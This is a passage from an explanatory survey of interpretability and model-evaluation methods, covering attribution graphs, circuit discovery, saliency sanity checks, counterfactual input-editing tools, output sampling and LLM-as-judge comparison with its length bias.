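| Texas | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 46% |
| Say a capital | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 23% |
| Error term | – | – | 0.5 | 19% |
| Other southern states | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 12% |

The total input is 2.0. The shares ignore the minus sign, so a feature that works against the answer can still count as influential.

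Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. To measure a node's influence on the answer, it multiplies the shares along each path from the node to the answer, then adds the products. Suppose the target feature above supplies 50% of the input to the answer "Austin", and the Texas feature supplies another 10% directly. The influence of the Texas feature is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.46 = 0.33.

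The pruning threshold sets how much of the total influence the remaining nodes must account for. At the default of 0.8, the program keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80%. Ameisen and colleagues show how pruning changes the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

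| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The team chose the default by hand to keep graphs readable. A small graph is therefore not evidence that the model did something simple.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

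The researchers labelled the features and merged related ones into groups called supernodes. One group represents Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt. The simplified graph has three main kinds of path:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"
- capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"
- Dallas → "Austin"

Features in a "say" group make a particular word more likely to come next. The graph therefore suggests that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut in parallel.

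Steering can test this reading. If the model uses the Texas group to find the capital, "Austin" should become less likely when the group is suppressed and more likely when it is amplified. Replacing it with another state's group should change the answer to that state's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the groups in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then suppressed the Texas group and activated California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that result. The result also agrees with the experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, who swapped the same two states in a different model using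 a different method.

Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the team kept the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of one group on the next is nearly certain to match the graph. Effects further along are a stronger test, especially whether the answer changes. Changing an answer also often took a drastic edit, in which the researchers pushed a group to a negative multiple of its normal activation because setting it to zero wasn't enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. However, Lindsey and colleagues settled the labels and groups before running the tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

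### What the analyst has to decide

The raw graph is of little use without an interface. In Anthropic's interface, the analyst hovers over or clicks on a node to see its details, follows strong edges backwards from the answer, and selects nodes to build a smaller graph. At each stage, they decide which paths to follow, what to call each feature, which features to merge, and which to leave out as obvious.

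Decisions about which features to group depend on the prompt. In "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, they included a feature in the Michael Jordan group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Both choices are reasonable, but they are hidden from someone who sees only the finished diagram, where each group is a box with a short name.

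The labels can be wrong even in a simple domain. When the team labelled arithmetic features from the examples that activated them, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could catch the mistake because they could check each feature on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. A feature that responds to harmful requests, for example, can't be checked on every possible input.

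Lindsey and colleagues found that a trained analyst could spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting some of the follow-up tests. But the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures take as long as the successes, an analyst spends four to eight hours for each useful graph.

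The transcoder must also be trained, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with two billion parameters. Each model needs this training only once, and many researchers can skip it. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can now generate graphs for popular open-weight models and explore them on Neuronpedia. The manual work has been harder to avoid. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that also processes images, but still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit, the set of connected parts that produces a behaviour.

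### Handing the grouping to a language model

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried perhaps the simplest way to automate this work. They built graphs for Gemma-2-2b and had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five activating examples and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then proposed groups for the 50 most influential features, sorted the remaining features into those groups, merged duplicate groups and dropped irrelevant ones. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40–80 features and about 60 cents for a graph of 585.

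They tested the pipeline on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. It missed a relevant feature in two of the others, and in the last, the pruned graph didn't contain one.

GPT-5 mini had the prompt as input and could presumably produce the label "Texas" from the word "Dallas" alone, so a group with that label would not be strong evidence by itself. But when Patel and colleagues steered the groups, setting a group's activations to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer and doubling them increased it, whether or not the model had originally answered the prompt correctly. So the groups seem to affect the answer, although the test covers only a mechanism that researchers already knew to look for.

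They also compared the pipeline's groups with human-made groups for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for human-made groups and 81–83% for automatic groups of similar size. In the other test, it had to pick which five of ten passages activated the group's features, and it scored about 82% for both kinds of group.

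The first test probably favours the pipeline, because it checks whether the feature descriptions in a group match, and the pipeline forms its groups from those same descriptions. A person might sensibly merge two features with different descriptions because they have the same effect on the answer, and would score lower for it. The scores are good evidence that the automatic groups are coherent, but they don't show that the features in a group have the same effect.

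The pipeline did worse on arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse to show the known structure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one set of features estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit. Labeling both sets "numbers" would hide that difference.

The low cost of automatic annotation lets researchers look for mechanisms nobody has thought of. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. A person would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to do the same work. GPT-5.4 then rated the graphs on criteria such as hidden intermediate steps and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers reviewed 10 of the graphs and found two of them interesting.

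One of the two graphs came from the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the text doesn't mention water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", and Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. A more ordinary explanation is that many rivers are called the North Fork of something, so river features would help predict "Fork" whether or not the model had planned the rest. In the other graph, the model was predicting the category of an Academy Award, and separate groups of features for animation, documentaries and other categories were active at once.

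Two interesting graphs out of 1,000 is a low yield for a first attempt, but finding them took little effort. We don't know how many of the 1,000 were interesting, because nobody reviewed 990 of them.

### Grouping by role instead of description

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups parts of the model by what they do on the prompts under study before describing them. It works directly with the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which avoids the transcoder's errors. For each neuron and prompt, it uses gradients to compute an attribution profile with two parts. The input attribution is how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation. The output contribution is how much the neuron raised or lowered each leading candidate for the next token.

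To compare two neurons, the system calculates the cosine similarity u of their input attributions and the similarity v of their output contributions. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

S = 2uv / (u + v)

If u is 0.9 and v is 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.5, but S is only 0.18. Two neurons therefore need to be similar in both respects to be grouped together. If both respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, S is zero. Grouping them would make steering less effective, because the effects of editing the two neurons would partly cancel out. The system averages S over the prompts where both neurons appear, then sorts the neurons into as many groups as the user chooses.

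Arora and colleagues used 64 groups on prompts about capitals and found one that the system labelled "Dallas Texas". Switching it off reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. "Austin" was still the most likely answer, so it can't depend on that group alone. Switching off a group for the first token of capital cities changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Another group suppressed southern capitals, and switching it off raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Most groups had little effect on their own.

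Arora and colleagues scored descriptions by how well another language model could predict the profiles from them. For eight groups that people had assembled, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's on inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and higher on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, the model that wrote the descriptions had 20 attempts at each, and only the best one counted.

### What the graph leaves out

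An analyst can bring back pruned nodes by raising the threshold. Error nodes are a more serious problem because nobody knows what they represent and they have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't find out where the refusal came from. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text like this, and unusual prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

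The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, a limitation it shares with Ferrando and Voita's method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that a feature for text following "(B)" led to the answer "B", but not how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention.

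The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, familiar names switch off Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for being unable to answer. The team found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the made-up Michael Batkin. The graph for the Michael Jordan prompt alone would not have included them.

Even the features in the graph might not work as shown, because the replacement model can reach the same output as the original model in a different way. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. A graph made with a cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. Other features in the layer-by-layer graph seemed to show Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph didn't show this.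 If the original model works the way the layer-by-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph is simpler but less faithful.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by removing features from the original model one at a time on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which influences matter. They also made the same edits in both the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged more with each further layer, so a long chain of features in the graph is less reliable than a single link.

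### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and a slightly different prompt may involve different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Comparing graphs feature by feature can therefore make a mechanism look less general than it is. Comparing groups of features would help, but the result would depend on how someone grouped them.

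There is some evidence that graphs for different prompts share a common core. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models encode concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using graphs for 100 prompts per concept. The outer parts of the graphs varied, but a small set of features recurred. The pattern was weaker for reasoning.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Other researchers look for the circuit behind a whole task, which is a small set of components or connections that is enough to perform it. This method differs from attribution graphs, but with either one, the explanation a researcher finds may not be the only one.

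Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start from the problem that replacing a few examples of a task with equivalent ones can change the circuit unpredictably. Their solution is to run the search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that nearly always appear. If each example has a probability p of being left out, and a part must appear in more than a fraction τ of the runs, its place in the circuit is guaranteed, with high statistical confidence, to survive up to r changes to the examples:

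r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

When p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

A part can be stable without belonging to the concept. If most of the examples share an irrelevant property, like the hands in the photographs of tench, the parts that respond to it will probably be stable too.

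Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a model can have very different circuits even for the same task. They used the task in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence with "Mary" and not "John". After finding one circuit, they searched for another, penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each got every example right with all other connections switched off. Repeating the search produced 20 good circuits with less and less in common. One circuit had only three connections, and the search still found good alternatives after any one of the three was removed.

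Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid explanation among many. In their results, however, removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. The second circuit can do the task alone, but what remains of it can't do the task alongside the rest of the model. The 96 connections that the circuits share may be essential in that setting, or the search may have found sets of connections that can do the task but aren't how the model normally does it.

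An attribution graph is less exposed to this second problem because it starts from what was active when the model produced its answer. But the graph depends on the transcoder, as the two Copenhagen graphs show, and a different set of features could give a different explanation that also passes the steering tests. Researchers can check for this by tracing the same prompts with different building blocks and seeing whether the same groups appear. Patel and colleagues have started doing this by running their pipeline on Gemma's raw neurons for the same 100 questions about capitals.

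## Changing the input and watching the output

External exploration needs only a model's answers, not the weights that attribution graphs require. The user picks a case, changes one thing about it, runs the model again and compares the results. Tools speed this up by making many changes, combining the answers and displaying the differences. Each comparison is a small experiment, so it can show that part of the input affects the answer, which a picture of activations can't do by itself.

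### Covering patches of a photograph

Painting over the red dot in the pizza photograph would test one part of a picture. An occlusion test does the same for every part. A program divides the image into patches, covers them one at a time, perhaps with a grey square, and records the score s for the class of interest:

dropᵢ = s(image) − s(image with patch i covered)

It then colours each patch by its drop. The made-up example below uses a 2 by 2 grid on two photographs. The first shows one dog, with its head in the top left patch and its body below. The second shows two dogs, with one head in each top patch.

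| Patch covered | One dog: probability of "dog" (drop) | Two dogs: probability of "dog" (drop) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top left | 0.30 (0.60) | 0.88 (0.02) |
| Top right | 0.89 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.02) |
| Bottom left | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| Bottom right | 0.92 (−0.02) | 0.90 (0.00) |
| Both top patches | 0.29 (0.61) | 0.10 (0.80) |

The map of the first photograph correctly highlights the head. The map of the second is almost blank because either head is enough for the network to recognize a dog, so covering one makes little difference. Only covering both heads shows how much they matter.

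Trying every combination of patches would reveal such cases, but the number of combinations doubles with each patch. A 2 by 2 grid has 16, and a 7 by 7 grid has over 500 trillion. Methods based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, average a patch's effect over different sets of covered patches, usually estimating it from a sample. For the two heads alone, uncovering the left one raises the probability by 0.78 if the right one is covered and by 0.02 if it is visible, an average of 0.40. The right head also gets 0.40, so the two values add up to the full drop of 0.80.

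Covering a patch can itself distort the result. A network may never have seen a grey square in training, so some of the drop in score may come from the square's edges or colour instead of the missing content. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that results also depend on patch size and on whether the score is for the predicted class or the correct one. Filling the patch with a blurred copy of the original keeps the image closer to a real photograph. However, blurring a patch of clear sky hardly changes it, so the drop will be small even if the network relies on the sky.

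### Gradient maps and a check that some fail

In its simplest form, a gradient saliency map colours each pixel by the gradient of the class score S with respect to that pixel, ∂S/∂x. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map without covering any part of the image. The method falls between an internal view and external exploration.

Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, which can be very different from the effect of removing part of it. In the photograph of two dogs, the gradient could be small on both heads. Researchers have therefore proposed many variations on the gradient method, and for years they often chose the ones whose maps looked most convincing.

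In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps as they went. If a map stays the same, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

| Method | How it works | Effect of randomizing the weights |
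|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Colours each pixel by ∂S/∂x | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | The map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value | The outline remains, but the signs are scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one | The outline remains, but the signs are scrambled |
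| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU | The map hardly changes |

Guided backpropagation makes crisp, attractive maps that look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no neural network. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize the labels. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

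Later work disputed the conclusions drawn from these results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. They built a task where the two maps should differ. Each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for a random one. So the method does depend on the weights, at least on some tasks.

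*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that bad maps can also pass the randomization check. A map of pure noise passes easily, because two noise maps never look alike. When the researchers blurred the regions each map ranked as most important, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the network's output substantially better than the plain gradient, although the gradient had passed the check.

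They also argued that a good map should partly survive when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay unimportant. This argument is weaker when every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's maps had survived that too.

More recent papers treat the check as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as one of several diagnostics. When looking at a single map, it makes sense to treat the highlighted region as a hypothesis and test it by covering the region.

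### Editing one record, comparing many

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to models that make predictions from tables as well as images. One of its demonstrations uses US census data to predict people's incomes. The user selects a person, edits a value such as years of education, and runs the model again.

The tool can also find a counterfactual for the selected person, meaning the most similar person in the dataset who received a different prediction. The two people may differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause. Editing a single value for the same person does, though it may create an unrealistic person, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

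Users can also divide the data into slices, for example by sex or by sex and age together, and compare the model's performance on each. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), the tool offers six measures of performance and fairness. Comparing slices reveals patterns that are hard to notice when examining one person at a time. But if the model predicts high incomes less often for women, the reason could be their recorded sex or something associated with it, such as working hours. Changing only the recorded sex and rerunning the model would test whether it directly affects the prediction.

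The Language Interpretability Tool lets users both edit text inputs and compare slices of a dataset. Tenney and colleagues include a case study on gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. A user can change "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor and a nurse and see whether the system picks a different person. Since one swap only shows an effect in one sentence, the user can compare accuracy across slices to see how widespread the problem is.

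### Comparing prompts and settings

With language models, users can vary the question as well as the data. PromptIDE compares how well different wordings of a prompt perform, so that users can improve it. It doesn't explain why a given prompt performed as it did, as *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026) points out, but that hardly matters to someone who only wants a prompt that works.

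Coscia and Endert built KnowledgeVIS for studying what a model has learned. The user writes a sentence with a blank for the model to fill and a slot for a list of subjects. The tool runs the model on the sentence with each subject and draws a heat map with a column for each version of the sentence and a row for each predicted word. Darker cells show higher probabilities, and hatched cells mark words missing from that version's top predictions. Two linked views compare the words' rankings and place each word closer to the versions that make it likely. A filter can show only the words that all the versions share.

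One expert who tried the tool tested BERT and two related models on sentences about who ate what. The models mostly got the grammar right, predicting singular and plural foods in the right places, but they predicted that both cows and wolves eat meat. The expert concluded, "The model isn't really looking at the syntax." This explanation doesn't fit the result very well, because the sentences about cows and wolves have the same syntax and differ only in the animal. The models may have lacked knowledge about cows, or "ate" may have favoured "meat" so strongly that the subject made little difference. Testing more sentences with other verbs would help to separate these explanations.

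To evaluate the tool, Coscia and Endert demonstrated it to six researchers and engineers who work on language, let them explore it freely and interviewed them. The experts found it useful and wanted to try it on their own models, but Coscia and Endert didn't compare it with another tool or check systematically whether the experts' conclusions were correct. One expert worried that the map of words could make chance patterns look important. The heat map's default colour scale adds to this risk because it is logarithmic, so the step from 0.001 to 0.01 looks as large as the step from 0.01 to 0.1.

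Users can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the model's settings. Perumal and Panda (2025), in *A Deep User Interface for Exploring LLaMa*, present controls for top-p and for two penalties on repetition. If a word has already appeared f times, its probability P becomes

P′ = P / [(1 + αf)(1 + β)]

where α is the frequency penalty and β is the presence penalty. With both set to 0.5, a word that has appeared twice falls from 0.30 to 0.10, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Ten students rated the interface highly, but they also asked for clearer explanations of what the settings do. The study didn't test their understanding. Since a model's output varies by chance anyway, a user who sees one answer at each setting can't tell how much of the difference the setting caused.

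### Removing phrases from a medical question

Deleting words from a prompt is the textual equivalent of covering patches of an image, and it has a similar problem. Removing words at random often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and a model's response to that may not reflect how it handles normal text. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a system that tries to avoid this.

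The program works out the grammatical structure of each sentence and groups words that depend on each other. In "pain in the neck", for example, it keeps or removes "in the neck" as a unit. On 5,000 sentences from five fields, it produced about 46 shortened versions per sentence, and an automatic checker found no new grammatical errors in 97.2% of them.

The user also sets a yes-or-no test for the answer, such as whether it contains a particular word. The system sends each version to the model five times and records how often the answer passes. It then estimates each phrase's Shapley value and colours the phrase by that value. A table below the phrases lists all the versions, which the user can sort, filter and group.

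In the paper's main scenario, a trainee doctor examines GPT-3.5's answer to an exam question. The patient in the question is 22 weeks pregnant and has a urinary infection, and the model correctly chooses the drug nitrofurantoin. The trainee merges the less interesting phrases, which reduces 26 segments to 14 and the maximum number of combinations from 67 million to about 16,000. "Burning upon urination" is among the phrases that most favour the right answer, and "pregnant" and "at 22 weeks gestation" also help.

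The trainee then groups the versions that contain both the symptom and the stage of pregnancy. Most lead to the right drug, but 20 do so less than half the time. Cheng and colleagues treat these as failures of the model, but some might be bad luck, because five answers are a small sample. A version with a true success rate of 70% would produce two or fewer correct answers out of five about 16% of the time.

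Next, the trainee replaces "22 weeks" with "38 weeks", a stage at which doctors should not prescribe the drug. The model now recommends it less than half the time for most versions, but not for all. This edit is more informative than a deletion because the new question has a known right answer. It shows that the model uses the stage of pregnancy, but not reliably enough for a doctor to depend on.

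A shortened question can be grammatical but still unrealistic. If the symptoms are removed but the list of drugs remains, the model has to guess, and its guess may depend more on the list than on the details about the patient.

Eight people tried the system on a different question. They rated it 4.62 out of 5 for exploring what-if scenarios but only 3.75 for explaining why the model gave its answer, and their confidence in using it averaged 3.50. Two found the Shapley values hard to interpret. Nearly all looked for the smallest change that altered the answer. One found that removing two apparently irrelevant phrases made the model answer incorrectly, which the coloured phrases alone would probably not have revealed.

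### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Ratings like these don't show whether users understood the model. A harder test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with a new or altered input. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran such tests on text and tabular data to compare five explanation methods. These included LIME, which estimates how much each part of the input matters, and Anchor, which looks for a rule that is enough to determine the prediction.

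Clear benefits were rare. LIME helped people predict the outputs of models that used tabular data, and a method that showed similar examples helped them predict how a model would respond to altered inputs. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much they helped, so the favourable ratings for KnowledgeVIS and LLM Analyzer are weak evidence that these tools helped users predict a model's behaviour.

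Technical training doesn't seem to protect people from misreading explanations. Researchers watched 11 data scientists use two established tools, including a popular package for Shapley values, to look for common problems in data and models, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur (2024) reports that several studies of practitioners and ordinary users have found similar misuse. Kaur lists the What-If Tool among toolkits with interactive features of this kind, but that isn't evidence that its users make the same mistakes. Testing an explanation on the spot might reduce over-trust, or might increase it if users stop after one edit that confirms what they expected.

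Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in *Would this change your answer?*, with AI agents in place of people. Their automated pipeline looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses to prompts, many of them from real users. An agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and samples 30 responses to each edited version. One investigation costs about $1–2.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing this function:

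```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by 15 or less. They gave another agent, Claude Opus 4.8, these claims and the original conversation, and asked how likely each claim was to be true. In some runs, the agent could consult one of three tools for inspecting the model's internals: sparse autoencoder features with generated explanations, a model that describes activations in words,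 or a model that answers questions about them.

None of the tools improved the agent's predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. This held for both models under study, and with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The output of the tool that describes activations contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the true claims.

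This is strong evidence that reading these outputs adds little for questions of this kind, at least for a capable agent. People might use the tools differently. The researchers also barred the agent from steering the model, since changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. The result doesn't apply when researchers can edit features as well as read them.

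### What an edit establishes

The experiment on randomNum shows that the parameter names caused most of Gemma's errors on that prompt. The renamed function does the same thing, and "a" and "b" are ordinary names, so the improvement is unlikely to come from the edit making the prompt unusual. The difference between 26 and 1 out of 30 is also far too large to be chance.

The agent goes further and proposes that Gemma relies on names that suggest a range instead of following the arithmetic. Other edits support this, since "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. But these edits don't show how the names affect the calculation inside Gemma, and Gemma might handle a longer program or another programming language differently. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat only the measured effects of the edits as reliable and expect many of the written explanations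 to be partly wrong.

Some outputs change after almost any edit to the input. In one example, the main character of a generated story changed from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. Someone who had made only one of those changes, such as deleting a phrase, might have concluded that the phrase made the model choose "Sarah". To guard against this, a user can also try a few edits that shouldn't matter, such as rewording an unrelated sentence, and see how much the output changes.

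## Comparing many outputs and several models

A language model picks its tokens by chance, so a prompt and its settings determine only an output distribution, meaning which answers the model gives and how often. A single answer is one draw from that distribution, and some patterns appear only across many draws. *Beyond One Output* describes a prompt for a short biography of a made-up historic figure. Each biography looks original on its own, but when the researchers collected many of them, most of the characters were named Elara.

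### How many answers are enough?

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of a model's answers, the chance that n separate answers all lack it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that occurs 10% of the time, this gives:

| Answers read | Calculation | Chance of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.9⁵ | 59% |
| 20 | 0.9²⁰ | 12% |

A reader needs to see 29 answers to bring the chance of missing a behaviour below 5% if it occurs 10% of the time, and 299 if it occurs only 1% of the time. Someone who reads 100 answers without finding a refusal can be fairly confident only that the model refuses less than about 3% of the time.

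Comparing two prompts by one answer each is even less reliable. If the model refuses 30% of the time with either prompt, exactly one of the two answers will still be a refusal in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of comparisons.

*Beyond One Output* reports on interviews with 13 researchers who use language models. They often sampled five to ten answers to get a feel for a prompt. If a behaviour appears in 10% of answers, a sample of five would miss it 59% of the time, and a sample of ten would miss it 35% of the time. One researcher, before she could use a program to send prompts, asked her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times in ChatGPT to find unusual answers.

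### Two models reading the same text

One way to compare two models without sampling is to give them the same text and see how well each predicts it. *LMDIFF* (Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) finds the probability each model gives to every token, based on the tokens before it, and the token's rank among all the tokens the model could have predicted. Changing the temperature alters the probabilities but not the ranks. The tool colours each token red or blue, depending on which model predicted it better.

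Differences near the top of the ranking matter most, so the tool can count every rank beyond 50 as 50. Ranks 1 and 5 are still four places apart, while ranks 60 and 400 are treated as tied.

The tool scores thousands of texts in advance and lists the 50 with the largest differences on each measure, to help users find texts worth reading. Strobelt and colleagues compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to reproduce its output, on common-sense questions followed by the correct answer. GPT-2 commonly ranked the answer one to five places higher than DistilGPT-2 did. In one extreme case, GPT-2 ranked the answer third and DistilGPT-2 ranked it 466th.

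A list of the most extreme examples can help find knowledge the smaller model lost, but it doesn't measure how much was lost overall. The list can also include faults in the data. For a collection of biology texts, it included meaningless repeated characters that GPT-2 happened to predict well. Strobelt and colleagues present the tool as a source of hypotheses that need statistical tests.

The two models must split text into the same tokens, which rules out many comparisons between models from different companies. The tool also needs each model's token probabilities. The text it analyzes may be one that neither model would write.

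### Asking which answer is better

Developers often want to know whether a new model's answers are better than the old one's. Human ratings are expensive, so many teams use another language model, called the judge, to compare the answers. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google tool for examining the results.

The judge rates each pair of answers, often several times, on a scale from 1.5 (A is much better) to −1.5 (B is much better), and a program averages the ratings. Model A wins if the average is above 0.3, model B wins if it is below −0.3, and anything in between is a tie. Suppose the judge rates a pair 1 four times and −1 twice. The average is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33, so A narrowly wins.

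The judge also gives reasons, which another language model condenses into bullet points. In this example, it would summarize only the four ratings that favoured A. A user would have to open the full ratings to see why the judge sometimes preferred B.

The tool displays the prompts, answers and scores in a table, next to three kinds of linked summary:

- Win rates for each category of prompt, such as coding or email writing, show when one model does better.
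- Counts of common reasons, such as "is more concise", show why the judge preferred each model.
- Phrases that are much more frequent in one model's answers show how the answers differ. Users can add their own measures, such as word count or the presence of bulleted lists.

Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool on their own recent comparisons. One noticed that the new model answered a coding question with only code, while the old model also explained the code. The employee filtered the table to coding prompts and found similar cases, and the judge had credited the old model with clear explanations much more often. Another employee looked at a category with an unusually high win rate, saw that many of the reasons mentioned conciseness, and counted the words. Some of the answers were very short and faulty, despite the high win rate.

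These cases show how linking a summary to individual answers can help, but the study didn't compare the tool with the spreadsheets people used before. The counts of reasons also need careful interpretation, because they are based on the judge's written explanations, which may not accurately describe why it chose an answer. One participant read many of the answers because the judge isn't always right. Another hid the scores and tried to predict them.

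### Errors made by the judge

An LLM judge can favour an answer for reasons largely unrelated to its quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of those extra words may have been useful. When the team limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

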